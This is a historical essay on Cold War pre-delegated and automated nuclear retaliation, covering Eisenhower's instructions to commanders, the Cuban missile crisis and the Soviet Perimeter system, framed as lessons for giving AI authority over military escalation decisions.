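# Lessons from pre-delegated nuclear retaliation for automating military escalation decisions

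## Delegated and automatic retaliation: the terms and the problem

Nuclear retaliation is a nuclear counterattack by a state that is itself under nuclear attack. Nuclear-armed states threaten retaliation to prevent such an attack, which is called deterrence. During the Cold War, both superpowers recognized that the people entitled to order a counterattack might be dead or out of reach before they could give the order. From the 1950s, the United States dealt with this problem partly through pre-delegation, in which leaders give a subordinate advance permission to use weapons under stated conditions without a further order. The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system. Armed forces now face a related choice about how much escalation authority to give artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the power to take a step that widens or intensifies a conflict.

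Nuclear deterrence depends on the belief that the military would retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation can therefore try to destroy the weapons or stop the order. To guard against the first, a state needs to be capable of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. The second kind of attack, a decapitation, kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation, and there are far fewer leaders and headquarters to target than missile silos. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects leaders to the weapons, and consists of the people and equipment that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. In *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Senate, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981)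 reported that the American system at the time depended on too few facilities and that most of its links to the forces worked reliably in only one direction.

### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast might take about 15. In 1981, Hamre and colleagues also estimated 15 minutes for submarine-launched missiles and thought that coastal targets might have less time.

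*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what has to happen in the meantime. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground radars provide confirmation by detecting land-based missiles about ten minutes after launch. Teams at the warning centers judge how likely it is that the attack is real, and increasingly senior people join a conference call until it includes the president. Someone then briefs him on his options. If he picks one, the Pentagon's command center can send the order in about a minute, and US land-based missiles can fire two minutes after their crews receive it. Submarines need about 15 minutes, or 12 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks.

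Waiting for radar uses up ten minutes of the 30-minute flight. A 1975 study from the RAND research institute, one of the declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That leaves 13 minutes for the assessment, the conference call, the briefing and the decision itself. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes for the president. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gets two or three at best. These figures probably differ partly because the longer one includes time to absorb the information, while the shorter one covers only the weighing of options. If the missile comes from a submarine and its flight takes 15 minutes, RAND's seven minutes would take up nearly half of that time.

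Better sensors do little about this. As Hamre and colleagues pointed out, more radars would give a president more information but no more time.

However, the deadline applies only if the missiles must leave their silos before the attack destroys them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that a president can always wait. They think the pressure to fire would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, a scenario they consider extremely unlikely. They are more concerned about decapitation, because a president who feared that the command system was about to fail, or that he would not survive, might feel pressure to order a strike while he still could.

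### The arrangements, from least to most decided in advance

The least automatic arrangement requires a new order from the leader. In the United States, the president alone decides, using whatever information the warning network and his advisers can provide. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a survey of all nine nuclear-armed states, find that neither the secretary of defense nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has a veto. The president can change his mind until the weapons are launched. After that, bombers can still turn back, but nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight. Refusals lower in the chain of command would also do little to prevent a launch. Knight-Boyle notes that five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and that the votes of two crews are enough to launch.

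Succession rules also settle in advance who decides if the leader cannot. The successor works from the same kind of evidence and is just as free to decide against retaliating. In American law, the line of succession runs from the vice president through the speaker of the House and on down the cabinet, and since 1980 one senior official has stayed away from events that gather the whole leadership in one place. A British prime minister may secretly name up to three nuclear deputies. Lewis and Tertrais know of no such procedure in China. Time is again the weak point. Hamre and colleagues warned that identifying and locating a president's successor might take a while.

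With pre-delegation, a leader hands over the decision itself, within limits. An officer may use this authority only when a stated circumstance, the trigger condition, holds. President Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders are the best-known case, but a narrower delegation lasted much longer. From the mid-1960s until 1992, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defense command, could use low-yield defensive nuclear weapons over the two countries' own territory and waters. Lewis and Tertrais report that he first had to try repeatedly to contact civilian leaders. An officer with such authority may choose not to use it, and leaders can withdraw it before a crisis. They can hardly countermand him during an emergency, since the usual reason for using the authority is that nobody can reach them.

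Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. In the American version the president still gives the order, so on the question of who decides it is no more automatic than the first arrangement. It belongs further along because planners have settled so much else: the targets, the procedure and the readiness to act on sensor readings alone. What remains for the president is close to a yes or no, and he can say no until the missiles leave. To protect the evidence, American practice requires two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, to show the same attack. (The term "launch under attack" often means the same thing. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer whom the National Security Archive cites, commanders with pre-delegated authority had to wait for confirmation of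 an attack, and the Strategic Air Command used the term for that delayed response.)

In automated retaliation, a system orders or launches a counterattack when its sensors detect set conditions, with little or no human decision at that moment. In the partly automated form, a person must still act at the end. Under the Soviet system Perimeter, for example, duty officers may send the launch order or decline to, once leaders have switched the system on, nuclear explosions have occurred on home soil, and all contact with political and military authorities has been lost. In the fully automatic form, a machine triggers the launch based on sensor readings, and people can stop it only by switching it off beforehand. Lewis and Tertrais describe the fully automatic "Dead Hand" as an idea from the 1980s that never went into service.

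Each arrangement on this list leaves less human control than the one before, but does not necessarily require weaker evidence of an attack. Perimeter acts only after detecting nuclear explosions, whereas a president who launches on warning acts on signals that may be wrong. A machine with a strict trigger condition could therefore be less likely to start a war by mistake than a person with a loose one. But if a fault ever satisfies the strict condition, there is much less left to stop the machine.

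### What the arrangements have to reconcile

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the basic difficulty the always/never problem. Weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise, and these two aims conflict. For example, a permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. It stops a rogue officer, but also a loyal one whose superiors died before they could send the code. Knight-Boyle records that the United States did not finish fitting a comparable control to its submarine missiles until 1997.

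Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or fears that waiting will leave it unable to respond. If two countries kept all their missiles in silos and each knew where the other's were, whoever fired first would win, so each would have a reason to fire as soon as it suspected the other of reasoning the same way. American officials disagreed about whether launch on warning would make a crisis more or less stable. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued around 1970 that it would make an attack on American silos risky and unattractive. K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff answered that in a crisis it could lead either side to act too hastily. Both may have been right, because a posture that discourages a planned attack can still make a frightened government hurry.

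Commitment credibility is the degree to which one side believes the other will carry out its threat. Suppose Soviet missiles had hit American bases but spared the cities. A president who then struck Soviet cities would be inviting an attack on his own, and Hamre and colleagues thought he might not do it. An attacker who foresees this has less to fear. Removing the president's choice would make the threat credible again, but it would also mean carrying it out even when no sane person would want to. A less drastic remedy is to keep the opponent guessing. According to the National Security Archive, a directive from President Reagan ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning but called for keeping Soviet planners strongly uncertain about the American response.

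A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. In 1979, human error put a test scenario of a Soviet strike into the American warning system. Ten years earlier, a White House analyst had reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, and had expected a new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. That rate is tolerable if a second sensor must confirm the warning. If two systems each erred once a year for ten minutes, the errors would overlap by chance about once in 26,000 years. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and the 1979 false alarm was not a sensor error. Chambers and colleagues note that staff correctly identified every past false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision on nuclear use, a reassuring record that depended on people checking the warnings.

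Some forces and procedures also make haste unnecessary. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reproduces an early Navy study which concluded that the nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher sure to survive in small numbers. Chambers and colleagues still judge submarines on patrol to be highly survivable. Airborne command posts help protect the ability to send a launch order. One American type can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centers are out of action, though such aircraft eventually need a runway. Since 1972, each British prime minister has also written letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. The choices that officials have put to prime ministers include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under allied command.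 Such a letter is a decision made in advance, but the commander who opens it does not have to act before an incoming missile lands.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

AI can enter these arrangements as a deciding system or an advising system. A deciding system has the authority to escalate. When its trigger condition is met, it fires or widens an attack already under way without a person approving that step, so it could start a war over everyone's objections. As with automated retaliation, the main questions are what evidence triggers it and who can stop it. An advising system has no such authority. It might classify an object on a radar screen, estimate an opponent's intentions or rank the available responses, but a person decides whether to act.

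The person may give that consent too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, and time pressure leaves little time to reconsider. Most of the inquiry into an advising system therefore concerns what the person can see apart from the machine's output, how long he has to decide, and what consequences he would face for disagreeing.

The AI now in nuclear command systems is advisory. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes narrow tools for jobs such as detection, monitoring and predicting equipment failures. One of them, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture for NORAD. U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions. It also promised a human in the loop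 for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use, meaning that a person must approve each such action before the system takes it.

The promise clearly rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it is harder to judge how well it protects against bad advice. The rule requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree works because people can see when the sensors disagree. A tool that merges hundreds of feeds into one picture might hide that disagreement from a president with three minutes to decide.

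## 1956–1964: Eisenhower authorizes commanders to use nuclear weapons in advance

American pre-delegation began with the problem of shooting down bombers. Antiaircraft weapons of the early 1950s had trouble hitting fast aircraft at high altitude, but a nuclear warhead could miss by a wide margin and still destroy a bomber with its blast. In August 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel on the technology of defense, intelligence and attack. In its February 1955 report, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel called for making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defense and giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It expected the minutes after radar picked up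 the bombers to be too few and too hectic to get the president's permission before firing. The panel was not very worried about people on the ground, because the warheads were small, would explode high up, and together would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb.

*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, issued in March 1956, left it to the president to decide what authorization to give in advance. Eisenhower gave the first such authorization on April 18, 1956, allowing air-defense forces to use nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, over the United States and its territories and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. The first nuclear air-to-air rocket, the Genie, entered service in January 1957. By 1961, air-defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

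Eisenhower's government meant to keep this delegation secret, but a commander disclosed it almost at once. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any available weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that his staff would probably be on the phone talking to people "when the thing went off". Hardly anyone noticed until a *New York Times* reporter cited the interview in October 1958.

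### The authorization of May 1957

By then Eisenhower had gone well beyond air defense. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 version that would have let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. (The documents usually say "expend" for firing or dropping a nuclear weapon.) The draft did not allow this in response to minor attacks or attacks on minor forces. It also limited the commander to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required him to report to the president immediately afterward.

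The State Department had to agree to the new authorization. *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a May 15 memorandum by Smith and Bowie, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept giving the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack had cut off the president. Eisenhower approved the authorization a week later.

The authorization extended the air-defense authority to three more situations, which *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* set out the following year. Commanders would be able to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States from the sea, in defense of American forces abroad and in international waters, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authority could extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. It would take effect only after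 the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department concurred and the president approved them, which took two and a half years.

### Arguing over the wording

At a White House meeting on June 27, 1958, Dulles argued against the instructions partly because the president's personal control of nuclear weapons was politically valuable, but he did not press this point. He was more concerned about the allies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that he thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American troops. Eisenhower was less worried about leaks because only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.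 He did object that the draft apparently gave some authority to a "local commander", which he said "would be getting pretty far out", although he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation.

The participants settled the question of allied consent with a compromise. Commanders abroad could not use nuclear weapons in violation of agreements with the host country, and the State Department would try to revise any agreement that got in the way. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, noticed that the draft weakened a paragraph of the 1957 text that had required the consent of the country concerned. The draft required only compliance with "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", and Eisenhower did not object.

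Lay raised other problems with the draft. It defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the country or to major American forces, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter an American harbor underwater. It let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also let commanders strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons, this kind of defense could amount to retaliation.

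Eisenhower went over the draft in September with Gordon Gray, his national security assistant, for about an hour and a half. According to Gray's notes, the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, the president edited it line by line. He removed the reference to a submarine in the harbor because there were other ways of dealing with one. He compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, presumably meaning that the United States did similar things without intending war. He found the paragraph on attacks against forces abroad far too broad, and he particularly did not want it to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union when the continental United States was neither under attack nor threatened. He had the general condition reworded so that the urgency must "clearly" rule out a decision by the president.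 He also required his specific approval for any commander at the level of the numbered forces who was to hold the authority.

He also worried that the section on retaliation could lead commanders to launch nuclear strikes on false information. He talked about this danger at length, recalling Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. He would not accept the section until it specified how a commander would confirm that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States.

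Eisenhower was still uneasy in December. According to the minutes of that meeting, the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray answered that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether a commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also cited the sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the paper stated only principles and that the orders to each commander would deal with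 such cases. Eisenhower did not pursue the point but kept the paper for further study.

Eisenhower approved a version of the instructions early in 1959, subject to revision. That November he wrote to Quarles's successor, Thomas Gates, that he did not want the language to give the military a license to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and wanted Gates to meet the commanders to make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, issued orders around December, and revisions to the general instructions continued until May 12, 1960.

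### The instructions as a decision rule

The officers who held the authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. They could use it only when there was clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or his successor (National Security Archive, 2001).

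The clearest statement of the rest is a one-page summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson on September 23, 1964. Johnson had approved an updated set of instructions that March, but they were essentially Eisenhower's. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, divided them into four situations:

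| Situation | Effort to reach the president | What the commander could hit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
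| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving his command | Hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

How much freedom a commander had in each row depends on what the American weapon would hit. An officer facing incoming bombers could fire almost automatically, but a commander who knew that nuclear weapons had already destroyed American cities still had to try to find the president. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a nuclear weapon was much less serious if it hit only military forces.

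That is reasonable if the worry is how many people the first American weapon would kill, but less convincing if it is what happens next. In the second situation the attack is only imminent, so a commander could destroy a Soviet submarine with a nuclear depth charge because he believed it was about to launch. If he was wrong, the United States would have used nuclear weapons first, on a Soviet crew, without consulting the president. Eisenhower had at least removed the loosest version of this trigger condition. In Burr's account of the 1959–60 text, the example is a submarine attack that launches missiles at the United States.

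In the two overseas and retaliatory cases, the main safeguard was a requirement for evidence. The order to the Strategic Air Command, in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required commanders to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Retaliation remained the president's decision unless he and the responsible defense officials had lost all immediate communication. Even then, the commander could apparently decide only if he could not reach the Joint Chiefs either and a nuclear attack had in fact occurred, authenticated by procedures that the president had approved, as Eisenhower had requested in 1958.

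The order to the Atlantic Command may have let its commander treat lost communications as proof of a nuclear attack. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he had to identify possible channels of communication beforehand and use every available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Declassifiers deleted much of the surrounding text, so it is unclear what he could do on that assumption. But the later section on retaliation refers back to an authentication procedure in what looks like the same passage. If so, the order may have set a weaker standard than Eisenhower had demanded. It would also have been weaker in this respect than the later Soviet system, which was to require nuclear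 explosions as well as lost contact.

The authority ended as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was legally acting for him. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Under these provisions, a commander could call off an attack he had ordered because of a misunderstanding, if contact returned soon enough and the weapons were on aircraft.

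### A conventional attack in Germany

The last row of the table covers the case in which the instructions allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first. Suppose that in 1960 Soviet divisions had crossed into West Germany without warning, using only tanks, artillery and conventional bombs, and had begun to overwhelm the American army there.

The American commander in Europe would first have asked whether this invasion counted as an attack under his instructions. They excluded minor incidents and covered a "major assault" by Soviet or Chinese forces in an area that major American forces occupied. For attacks on those forces, the criterion was an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". An invasion of this size would clearly have qualified, even without nuclear weapons on the Soviet side. Burr observes that, apart from a reference to missiles, the text did not specifically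 distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. Gray had told Eisenhower in person that it covered both.

Next he would have had to try to reach the president. The telephones in Washington would probably have worked, since nobody had bombed the city, and if the president had answered in time, he would have made the decision. But the general would have had to keep trying only as long as he could do so and still preserve his command. If his army was about to collapse, he could have concluded that he would lose his forces if he spent another ten minutes on the line. He would also have had to respect any agreement with the West German government.

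He could then have used nuclear weapons against the attacking forces. The sources differ on how far behind the front he could have struck. Quarles had told Eisenhower in 1958 that commanders could pursue an attacker into any territory except the Soviet Union, which would have allowed strikes on airfields in East Germany and Poland, while Gray had promised only enough force to remove the local threat. He could not have struck Soviet territory unless the United States itself was attacked. Yet a memorandum by Admiral Arleigh Burke, which Burr published, shows that the war plans of the American part of the allied headquarters in Europe gave first priority to an "immediate, automatic" attack on 11 control centers, seven of them in the Soviet Union. Delegated authority could not have covered those seven in a war confined to Germany.

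Eisenhower had insisted that the instructions set a limit at the Soviet border. That limit could have prevented a general war only if Soviet leaders respected it too, after American nuclear weapons had killed their soldiers. If they had replied with a strike on the United States that cut off the president, the third row would have applied, and the Strategic Air Command could have attacked the Soviet Union without any commander having broken the rules. In a January 1961 memorandum quoted in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if ...". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

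### Eisenhower's reasons and Roman's criticism

The political scientist Peter Roman called these arrangements "Ike's Hair Trigger" in the title of a 1998 article. According to Burr, Roman asked why civilian leaders would choose to give up some control over nuclear weapons and accept the greater risk.

Eisenhower authorized nuclear use in advance partly to guard against an attack that killed the country's leaders or left them too little time to respond. He also expected to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in Europe, as American and allied plans at the time assumed, so he did not see a nuclear reply to a conventional invasion as a separate kind of decision. And he doubted that Soviet leaders would ever choose to destroy themselves by attacking. If they never attacked, the instructions would go unused, so he could tolerate some risk in the wording. The National Security Archive argues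 that the presidents approved the instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out exchange, since the instructions kept a clash in Europe from automatically becoming an attack on the Soviet Union.

Of the cases in the table, these reasons are strongest for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States, when the president might be dead and nuclear war would already have started. They are much weaker for a conventional attack in Germany, when the president would probably have been alive and reachable and the United States would have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Roman's question is hardest to answer in that case, and Eisenhower's remarks about torpedoes and the *Panay* suggest that he knew it. He wanted the decision to depend on degree but admitted that the possible circumstances were infinitely varied.

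In the end, Eisenhower relied on the character of his commanders. Burr describes him as highly confident that they would not overstep their instructions. One small piece of evidence on the other side concerns General Partridge. In October 1958, Quarles asked why the air-defense authority was in the newspapers. The Pentagon had cleared an interview with Partridge, but his command had since received a message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge disregarded the message because its wording left him unsure whether it applied to him. Quarles sympathized, and the Pentagon distributed more precise rules. The interview put nobody in danger, but a loyal officer with nuclear authority had read an unclear order in the way that left him more freedom, which careful drafting of the nuclear instructions was supposed to prevent.

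### Secrecy, denial and release

Few people could check the drafting. Officials made only three copies of the 1958 draft and planned to send the commanders their orders sealed. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, showed Kennedy the book of advance authorizations on January 19, 1961, the day before the inauguration. The National Security Archive notes that even people writing top-secret studies of the command system's weaknesses could not freely discuss the authorizations. The Soviet Union was not supposed to know about the delegation, apart from the air-defense authority, so the United States could not use it as an announced threat.

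During the 1964 presidential campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked about commanders' advance authority. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle on September 16 that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. This was untrue, and for air defense it contradicted what Partridge had told a national magazine seven years earlier. On September 22 Bundy told Johnson that the position was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He recommended a statement acknowledging that presidential instructions already existed for some "very specialized contingencies". In his summary of the four situations the next day, Bundy suggested that Johnson might draw on the distinction between hitting military forces and devastating a country, but Johnson did not correct the record.

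The historian David Alan Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to the instructions in 1983. Researchers began requesting the text in 1989, and the National Security Archive joined them in 1993. In March 1998 the Archive published 16 documents, many of them heavily redacted. Later that year it appealed to a government panel that can overrule agencies' decisions to keep documents secret, and obtained the full text of the May 1957 authorization, along with Bundy's summary and a fuller record of the December 1958 meeting. The same panel released most of the general instructions on April 4, 2001, and the Archive put them online that May.

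Some of the text remained secret even then, apparently because the Defense Department's representative on the panel objected that it related to war plans still in effect. The missing passages matter most in the orders to individual commanders, because Quarles had promised Eisenhower that those orders would address his torpedo question. The surviving copies are incomplete, and lines drawn across their pages suggest that later versions may have replaced them. The declassifiers withheld four pages, most of the guidance on what the commander could do, and even the subject line from the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, the order that would have governed a war in Germany.

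## 1961–1968: The Cuban missile crisis, locks on weapons and the rewriting of the orders

On the day before the inauguration, Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of advance authorizations as one item in a long briefing. Goodpaster's account, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), also covers the satchel of emergency papers, a separate document for authorizing nuclear use in an emergency, and the plans for moving the president out of Washington. Eisenhower ordered a trial run of the helicopters, which arrived in five minutes. Goodpaster presented the authorizations as a safeguard of "great value" in making sure that nobody could catch the United States by surprise, and he recorded no discussion of their risks.

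Eleven days later Bundy sent his warning about a subordinate who could not reach the president, in a memorandum about inherited policies that needed review. Kennedy still left the orders in place, which the National Security Archive describes as a tacit reaffirmation. He seems not to have explained why, but the most likely reason is that Goodpaster's argument still held. If Kennedy had revoked the orders without replacing them and a surprise attack on Washington had then killed him, nobody would have had clear authority to respond. By the summer of 1961, the crisis over Berlin also made it a bad time to look less ready.

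By then the wording of the orders mattered a great deal, because the military already had most of the weapons. In 1948 President Truman had refused to take atomic bombs out of the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy* forwarded a history of what happened next and suggested in May 1961 that Kennedy be briefed on it soon. Truman and Eisenhower had transferred more and more of the stockpile, until the Commission held less than 10 percent. An officer who wanted to use a nuclear weapon therefore rarely needed a civilian to hand it over, and was restrained mainly by his orders and the people under him.

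On August 31, 1961, Kennedy asked Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to have a task force give urgent attention to tighter control over nuclear weapons in NATO, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. General Partridge, who four years earlier had told a magazine about his own advance authority, headed the task force.

Eisenhower's instructions were still in force when Kennedy announced on October 22, 1962, that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Two days later the Strategic Air Command went to Defcon 2, one step short of a state of war. Kennedy was particularly concerned about the Jupiters, nuclear missiles in Turkey that could reach the Soviet Union. According to History News Network, he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs order the crews not to fire without his personal authorization, even if the Soviet Union attacked them in reply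 to American action in Cuba. Nitze later reported that the Chiefs considered such instructions to be "already out", but Kennedy asked for a new order anyway.

This was a sensible way to narrow a delegation during a crisis, but it depended on the president thinking of the particular case in time and on the new instruction reaching the crews before an attack did.

### What General Pliyev was allowed to do

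The Soviet government had to settle the same question for General Issa Pliyev, who commanded its forces in Cuba. Besides the medium-range missiles the Americans had photographed, he had tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion: short-range Luna rockets, cruise missiles and bombs for Il-28 aircraft.

The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, considered delegation and decided against it. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes a written order of September 8, 1962, that would have let Pliyev use tactical missiles against American troops if he lost contact with Moscow and all other means of defense proved insufficient. These conditions resemble those in Eisenhower's instructions for forces overseas. Malinovsky never signed the order. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), issued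 the same day, reserved any decision to use the Soviet forces in combat for the Soviet government.

On October 26, Pliyev apparently cabled Moscow that the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike. Pliyev asked Moscow to approve his decision to move warheads closer to their missiles and to let him prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Soviet leaders refused both requests. At 16:30 the next day, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. (Trostnik and Pavlov were code names for Malinovsky and Pliyev.) Kramer, who wrote before the Russian archives released this text, dates two similar cables to October 22 and 25, so either Moscow repeated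 the ban or his dates are slightly off. Moscow had no delegation to withdraw, because it had drafted one similar to what Pliyev requested but left it unsigned.

The ban held, but Kramer points out that the weapons in Cuba had no technical locks to enforce it. The only real barrier was that Soviet troops stored the warheads apart from the missiles, so Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of people all along the chain of command to use one. It is uncertain how reliable this barrier was. On October 27, the most dangerous day of the crisis and the day of Malinovsky's telegram, local Soviet officers broke a rule about conventional weapons. Their forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although they were allowed to fire only on attacking aircraft. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrongly believed that Castro had ordered it.

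According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads in Cuba, the first of which arrived on October 4 and the last of which left on December 1. About a week after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the medium-range missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep the tactical warheads under his command because nobody had yet discussed withdrawing them. On November 20 Malinovsky ordered home 6 bombs, 12 Luna warheads and 80 warheads for cruise missiles. The American forces preparing to invade Cuba could therefore have run into 98 nuclear weapons that their commanders had no reason to expect. Because the Americans did not know about these weapons, the weapons could not deter an invasion, but they would have made one far more dangerous than it looked.

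Kramer concludes that the crisis made Moscow more determined to keep central control of its nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders decided they needed technical devices as well as strict procedures, especially for weapons abroad. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union arranged to store nuclear warheads in several Eastern European countries, but the host governments had no say in their use. A senior officer from one of these countries recalled that none of his countrymen could enter the storage sites. Kramer is cautious about how much of this resulted from the crisis because he could not see the most important documents, which are in Moscow.

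### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev listed no torpedoes. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left their Arctic base on October 1 as part of the same operation, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) has collected the evidence about one of the submarines, B-59. Valentin Savitsky was its captain, and the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, was also on board.

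The Russian documents on the deployment were still secret in 2022, so it is unclear exactly what Savitsky's orders allowed. The Archive assumes that a captain could use his weapons once he was at war. If so, the trigger condition was that a war had begun, and he might have to judge for himself whether it had. A submarine deep underwater cannot receive ordinary radio messages, so a crew kept down by pursuers can lose contact with headquarters when they most need news.

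The American ships pursuing B-59 were trying to make it surface. The US Navy signaled to submarines with practice depth charges, which make a small explosion in the water. Kennedy had discussed the procedure with his advisers, and the United States had issued a notice explaining the signals. But the crews were in a poor state to interpret explosions calmly. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the submarines. In a report drafted that December, their commanders stated that an American torpedo had narrowly missed another submarine, B-36.

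On October 27 an American helicopter crew dropped signaling charges and then heard over sonar the sound of hatches slamming, which convinced them that they had found a submarine. B-59 surfaced that evening with its batteries exhausted, and accounts of what happened next conflict.

Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, searchlights, more than 300 shells from automatic cannons, and destroyers cutting dangerously close in front of the boat. Savitsky, the captain, came up into this, was blinded and "could not even understand what was happening". Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or past it. In his version, the answer became clear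 within a couple of minutes. He did not mention any order involving the nuclear torpedo, or anything he had done himself.

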